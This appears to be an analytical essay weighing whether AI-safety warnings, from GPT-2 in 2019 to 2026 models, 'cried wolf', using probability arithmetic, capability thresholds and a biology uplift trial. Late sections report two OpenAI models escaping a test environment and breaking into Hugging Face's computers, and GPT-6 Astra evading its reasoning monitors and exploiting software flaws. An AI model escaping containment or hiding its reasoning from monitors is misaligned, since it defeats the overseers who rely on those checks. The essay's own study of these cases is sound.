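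A company's desire for publicity makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a company with nothing to gain would issue a warning 80% of the time when a danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. Its warning should raise a 50% belief in the danger to about 89%. If the company wanted publicity, and so warned 60% of the time when there was no danger and still 80% of the time when there was, its warning should raise the belief only to about 57%.

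It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's warning reflects real concern or uses fear as marketing. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passed on a friend's view that nobody can tell the two apart. He therefore wanted governments to examine such claims. Olson also found it hard to judge Anthropic's warnings without access to the model. If outsiders can't tell the difference, they can't conclude that a warning was only marketing.

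Some critics judged the warnings before seeing results, so outcome bias can't have affected their judgment. In February 2019, The Next Web called GPT-2's writing "Impressive, not terrifying" and proposed a duller headline about a better text generator. That was a reasonable reading of GPT-2, though OpenAI was partly worried about later models.

### How much two quiet outcomes should count

Someone who warns of a 10% danger may be one of two kinds of warner. The first is right about the risk, so the harm follows 10% of the time. The second warns when there is no danger at all. A listener who initially thinks the two kinds equally likely hears two such warnings from the same person, and neither harm occurs.

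Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a warner is right that each of two events carries a 10% risk of harm, or wrong because neither carries any. Two quiet outcomes have a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if the warner is right, and are certain if the warner is wrong. Seeing both events pass quietly therefore lowers the probability that the warner was right from 50% to 0.81/1.81, or about 45%. If each warning had meant a 90% risk, two quiet outcomes would have had a chance of only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the probability that the warner was right would fall to about 1%.

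| Belief beforehand that the warner is right about the risk | After two quiet outcomes, if each warning meant 10% | If each meant 50% | If each meant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | 1% |
| 80% | 76% | 50% | 4% |

If a warning put the risk at 10% and the harm didn't happen, skeptics and believers should both trust the warner about as much as before, but if it put the risk at 90%, nearly everyone should stop trusting the warner. A critic who thinks OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release probably takes the stated risk to be near 90%, while a defender who remembers that OpenAI had concerns and wasn't sure takes it to be much lower, so the two can disagree completely even if both do the arithmetic correctly. Neither OpenAI nor the Institute gave a number, so nobody can say what risk they meant, but their wording is much closer to 10% than to 90%.

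The example is also too harsh on the warners in one way, because it treats OpenAI and the Institute as one person. They had different worries, and the Institute was asking OpenAI, among others, to stop. If we judge each on its one quiet outcome, the belief falls from 50% to 47% for a 10% warning and to 9% for a 90% one.

The amount of time that has passed also matters. Suppose the letter's signatories meant a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly. The risk would then have been only about half of 1% in the six months to September 2023, and a little under 4% in the three and a half years to October 2026. Someone who gave their warning even odds of being right would lower that to about 49% after seeing no catastrophe by now.

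Little harm followed from GPT-2 itself, but if OpenAI was warning about the technology, the later misuse is modest evidence that it was not prone to seeing danger where none exists. OpenAI had also published GPT-2's predecessor without any such concern, as Shibuya noted, which counts slightly in its favor because it shows that OpenAI was not raising the alarm about every model.

### A search for specific failed predictions

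If AI safety advocates have a long record of failed predictions, somebody should be able to list them. In December 2024 the advocate who had checked Guo's claims asked on Twitter for examples, and in January 2025 published the results on an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. To count, an example had to be a specific prediction of catastrophe that events had since refuted.

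No reply met that standard. The nearest were the Future Society's low threshold, which was a proposal, and a claim that the protest group StopAI had once said every model above 10^23 operations risked sudden extinction, then removed the statement from its website. The advocate couldn't verify the claim about StopAI but thought it would be a clear case of crying wolf if true. Other replies named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He has repeatedly refused to give dates, which the advocate thought was either to his credit or a huge evasion, depending on one's point of view. Several people brought up GPT-2, but the advocate dismissed it because OpenAI had been concerned about misinformation and other misuse.

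This is weak evidence that no failed predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the advocate's followers mostly agreed with the advocate, so the people most likely to know of a failed prediction may never have seen the request. The advocate also set the standard and judged the replies.

The search apparently missed a candidate. Grady and Castro had written in 2023 that Yudkowsky once predicted the "Singularity", which they defined as the end of humanity through superhuman AI, by 2021. If they described his prediction correctly, it was specific, and it failed. That would count against him, but not against OpenAI's announcement or the letter, neither of which relied on it.

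The advocate also looked at five public accusations of crying wolf, including one by Roose, and found that none cited a specific failed prediction. This is better evidence, because people who make an accusation in public have good reason to include their best example, though the advocate chose which five to examine. The finding suggests that critics often rely on a general impression, but there could still be a few real failures that they didn't look up.

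Some warnings will become easier to judge. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. The advocate accepted an earlier deadline for the movement, conceding that it would be fair to say it had cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within ten years, or by about the beginning of 2035.

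### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI seemed to side with its old critics when it attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected gradual progress and favored iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and adjusting the safeguards. Nolan took this as a concession that the fears of misuse had been overblown.

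OpenAI conceded less than that in the quoted words. Taking more care than a system seems to need can still be sensible if the purpose is to practice for stronger systems. OpenAI was saying that it would now weigh the matter differently. It did not say that a forecast had failed, and in 2019 it had made no forecast about GPT-2 that could have failed.

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the 2019 release, rejected the explanation about a sudden jump. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. The four versions published over nine months support this argument. He also said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, but this is harder to check because he named none of them.

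Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying that concerns are alarmist and that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger should stop a release, and he called this "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced systems. A simple calculation supports him. If a delay does 1 unit of harm and prevents a loss of 100, a company that delayed only when it was 90% sure of that loss would go ahead at a risk of 80%, losing 80 units on average to avoid losing 1. But he wrote only that it "feels as if" OpenAI was setting such a standard, and the passage about GPT-2 doesn't state one.

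Robert Trager, who co-directs a research program on AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, so releasing it all at once would have been a large step by his standard, and publishing it in four sizes made the steps smaller. Trager also criticized OpenAI for leaving this kind of staged release out of its new account.

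Neither side was neutral. OpenAI had products to sell and a reason to present long delays as a thing of the past, and Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make. Gary Marcus told Nolan that the 2025 post was marketing, "a way to hype AGI". Critics had said much the same about the 2019 warning, so the charge of marketing can't show whether the warning or the 2025 post was right. OpenAI had called its original decision an experiment without saying what result would count as failure, so six years later OpenAI and Brundage could still disagree about how the experiment had turned out.

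## Withheld models and pause calls since 2025 that named a test

In December 2023 OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, a policy that partly provides the advance test its GPT-2 decision had lacked. It contains capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. The two relevant levels are High and, above it, Critical.

### How a threshold makes a precaution checkable

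A threshold specifies an ability, a test for it, and the safeguards required if a model has it. OpenAI could have written one for GPT-2, promising, for example, to withhold the model if readers believed its articles as often as real ones and to release it once a detector caught 99.9% of its text. In Cornell's survey, readers found GPT-2's articles credible less often than real ones, so the model would have stayed below the threshold.

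People can check a warning of this kind before any disaster happens, because it includes the developer's rating of what the model can do. That rating can be too high or too low.

However, evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a well-defended computer during a test, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the company's own evaluations a "lower bound" for this reason. A developer with unclear results therefore has to decide whether to act without proof, as OpenAI did in 2019, but the doubt now concerns an ability that people can keep testing.

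### The biology rating of ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review.

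OpenAI did not withhold the model, so the precaution was a much smaller burden than the GPT-2 delay had been for people who wanted to use GPT-2. A low probability of harm was therefore enough to justify it. If the safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent half of a loss of 100,000 units, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.002%.

An experiment could show that the feared ability was absent if novices given the model with its safeguards off got no further than novices given only the internet. That result would not make OpenAI's original statement false, though, because OpenAI had claimed only that it couldn't be sure. When it released GPT-5 a few weeks later, OpenAI gave the reasoning version the same rating in almost the same words. A company can repeat a precaution like this indefinitely, but outsiders learn less from the rating each time if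 nobody runs a decisive test.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the safeguards. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published the week after the release, a critic pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a High rating. The critic found the standard so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

### What a laboratory trial says about the rating

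An experiment similar to the one described above was already under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

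The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. After practicing with pipettes, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble two rings of DNA and produce a virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Participants had no instructions or list of the right materials, and had to choose from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

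The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The experts predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. They also overestimated how many people would succeed with the internet alone.

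The trial is weaker evidence against OpenAI's rating, partly because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose someone initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely. If the test has a 5% false positive rate, finding no significant difference should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, gives about 22%. The result therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

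Other results point to a moderate benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a model that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

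The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they helped little because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners learn more from seeing someone handle cells than from reading about it.

The trial also tested mostly other models. Participants had OpenAI's o3, along with models from Google and Anthropic, but not ChatGPT agent, and they got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39. BGR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI rated o3 below High. The trial is therefore better evidence about that lower rating, which it supports. If the novices with AI had succeeded far more often, OpenAI would have underrated o3.

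OpenAI had not said how large an increase counted as meaningful help, so it is also unclear what result would have justified a High rating. Hong and colleagues noted that experts had no agreed standard either. Two people could accept every number in the trial and still disagree about the rating because one thought a 1.4-fold increase alarming and the other thought it trivial. The definition of a novice matters too. In June OpenAI had written of novices "with basic relevant training", and some of the participants probably had less than that, since a third of them studied sciences other than biology.

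Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst case. They had provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and a later model or a more practiced user might do better. They published in February 2026, so OpenAI could not have known the result in July 2025. The information available to OpenAI then was closer to the experts' forecast, and judged against that forecast, a precaution with few drawbacks was reasonable.

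### Claude Mythos Preview and the return of GPT-2

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone. Willison wrote that Anthropic had discussed the model's ability to turn a known flaw in a program into a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack. He thought this ability made a model much more dangerous than one that could only find flaws.

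Anthropic's concern was more precise than OpenAI's in 2019. A tester could give the model 100 recently discovered flaws and count how many of its exploits worked. If almost none did, Anthropic would have been wrong about the model's ability, whether or not anyone later used it in an attack. But Anthropic chose who could use the model, so access was an obstacle, as it had been for EFF in 2019. Because of this, Marcus wanted governments to examine such claims.

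Withholding a model that can find software flaws can also give defenders time to fix them, if defenders get the model before attackers have an equally good one. EFF objected in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, that nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe a fake article, but programmers can fix software. Counting the repairs made during the delay would show whether defenders used the time.

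On 8 April the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) linked to a February 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, and another user called the link "obviously in response to Mythos". Some commenters treated GPT-2 as the first in a line of exaggerated claims by OpenAI. One suggested that any company would call its product too dangerous for the public if it wanted to sell it to selected corporations. Another thought a truly dangerous program would never be sold to anyone for $20 a month.

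Others defended the 2019 decision. One quoted OpenAI's statements about cheaper disinformation and the need for a more skeptical public, and wrote that things had turned out "just like that". The commenter who had noticed the connection with Mythos said that Anthropic's 250-page paper on the model described abilities that nobody had seen before. A user who said he had trained a rival to GPT-2 recalled that friends at OpenAI had pressed his team not to publish it. If so, OpenAI's efforts to persuade its peers in 2019 extended beyond the groups that announced they were holding back.

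These comments are anonymous or nearly so, and show only how people used the comparison. The comparison is a weak argument against Anthropic. The release of GPT-2 without evident harm shows either that one developer's caution was unnecessary for one model or that the harm was hard to see. It is little evidence of whether a different model can attack computers, which testers can check directly. The argument about the $20 subscription also leaves out that developers now sell a model widely while blocking its most dangerous uses.

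In June a reader discussing Shibuya's tutorial argued that caution was fairer for GPT-2 than for Mythos. In 2019, the reader wrote, nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do, whereas by 2026 the social effects were better understood and the warning about Mythos was "a marketing gimmick". But experience with machine-written text is a poor guide to automated hacking, which was as new in 2026 as fluent text had been in 2019. Another reader asked what kind of announcement anybody would accept as genuine. A reasonable answer would be one that names an ability and publishes a test that an outside body can repeat. OpenAI partly met that standard that summer.

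### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

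On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions wherever it was acting on its own.

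OpenAI followed its "cannot rule out" statement with further testing that could have shown that Astra fell short of the Critical level. It reported the outcome 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and concluded that the model had reached that level. Without this follow-up, the statement would have been empty, because it described the company's doubt and had no deadline.

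Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model builds exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could take control of a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a single file. In a well-defended operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

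This is far better evidence than OpenAI offered for any of the misuses on its 2019 list. The makers of V8 can confirm or deny the two new flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to them. The published evidence still does not quite meet the first condition as written. OpenAI described attacks on a browser and an operating system, which may not count as "many" systems, and it did not say how much the experts contributed. Its summary of the threshold also loosened "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to set up the attack and step in occasionally.

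The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. These drawbacks weigh against the suspicion that OpenAI only wanted to make its model sound powerful, since it could have published the test results without accepting the restrictions.

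OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The framework required OpenAI to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That claim is harder to refute because OpenAI set no number for what is sufficient.

Outsiders can form their own opinion from the test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and there were no other safeguards, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI uses additional filters and bans suspicious users, so the real figure should be lower, but OpenAI did not publish it.

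OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that Astra writes as it works, to catch misbehavior that doesn't come from a malicious user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this monitoring had become less dependable. Astra controlled what it wrote better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, included less incriminating information, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. These findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules overall. By publishing the finding, OpenAI gave critics specific evidence to use against its own safety claim.

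### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI's longest stop that summer followed an accident in July, when two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems better, expanded monitoring and strengthened the training that teaches models to respect limits. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until it had set stricter requirements. The large run restarted on 28 August, but on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

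Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that AI safety experts believed the models behind the attack might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required a temporary pause. Whether they had depends on details such as how well defended Hugging Face was and how much of the attack the models planned themselves. OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the experts, because a threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards.

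Even so, critics could not have accused OpenAI of breaking a rule of its own with GPT-2, because in 2019 it had said only that misuse or a worrying finding might change its plans.

The July attack was also the kind of evidence Aaronson and LeCun had wanted in 2023, visible harm, though it was much less severe than the "major human tragedy" Aaronson had in mind. OpenAI acted after a relatively small accident, as people who trust early warnings would hope. But its tests had not led it to stop before the accident, which is the weakness of relying on accidents.

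OpenAI paused while its rivals continued, which counts against the Future of Life Institute's 2023 claim of an "out-of-control race", but the pause lasted only two weeks and followed a serious embarrassment. Ng and LeCun had argued in 2023 that laboratories would pause only if governments made them. OpenAI's pause is a small counterexample, but other events in 2026 support their view. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities, according to Fortune (29 July 2026). Willison thought officials had missed an important difference between Anthropic's two models, because Fable was more likely than Mythos to refuse to build exploits. Testers could settle that by giving both models the same requests.

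### "Pacing the Frontier" compared with the 2023 letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July 2026, of which 267 were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic's staff and 330 from OpenAI's. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were both at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. They also included Laura Weidinger, Joe Carlsmith and Tyna Eloundou, whose work the Future of Life Institute had cited in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

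| Subject | 2023 letter | 2026 statement | What would refute the 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI that competes with people "can pose profound risks" | There is "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI | No single event, since it has no odds or date |
| State of AI | Systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks | Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | Evidence that the companies believe otherwise |
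| Control today | Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems | No claim | Nothing |
| Competition | Laboratories are in an out-of-control race | Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone | Companies that slow down alone and lose nothing |
| Feasibility | Society has paused other technologies and can pause this one | The world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately | A working way to verify a slowdown |
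| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | The American government should support an international effort to develop those tools | Nothing |
| If nobody acts | Governments should impose a moratorium | No fallback | Nothing |
| End of the pause | When systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt | No pause to end | Nothing |

The two texts contradict each other on whether a pause was feasible. In 2023 the Institute asked for an immediate, verifiable pause, before governments had the means to verify one. The 2026 signatories agreed with the letter's critics that nobody had a way to enforce such a pause, and gave this as the reason for their request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked for neither a stop nor a pause.

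Preparing to slow down takes far fewer resources than slowing down, so it is justified at a much lower risk. Suppose a slowdown causes a loss of 100 units, a catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000, and a slowdown would prevent half of the catastrophe's loss. Slowing down immediately is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 2%. If developing the tools for a slowdown takes 1 unit, and they let people wait until they know whether the danger is real, developing them is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.02%. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100 could therefore all sign a call to develop the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

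The statement's broad support made it less clear. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a clause-by-clause critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, and that the public would hear the first while many signatories meant the second. He also thought security measures would be useless against AI systems able to improve themselves. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits to commuters.

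The blogger thezvi, who supported the statement, agreed that it was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right choice because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Both claims may be right. But the ambiguity also protects the signatories from being proved wrong, as missing probabilities protected OpenAI in 2019. They can say they foresaw small security failures if these continue, and nobody can show that they predicted anything worse if it doesn't happen.

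As with the 2023 letter, a signature is weak evidence of what a person believes. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague who signed was against stopping. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Most employees had not signed, but that is no evidence that they disagreed.

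A commenter whom thezvi quoted only as Nick had considered slowing down pointless and thought that a year's pause at GPT-2 "wouldn't have changed anything". He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers, and came to think that six extra months might be decisive. He argued that the value of a delay depends on how much useful work people can do during it. The amount of work is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers could compare the number of safety problems they solved in six months with AI agents to the number they solved in an earlier six months without them.

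The 2026 statement, however, has no threshold of its own. In its endorsement, OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to slow it down. The Future of Life Institute had quoted almost the same phrase from OpenAI in 2023 and replied that the point had come. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was by then discussing the "need" to slow AI. But OpenAI's endorsement gave no figure for how much acceleration would be too much, although the company had spent more than two years writing and applying thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.
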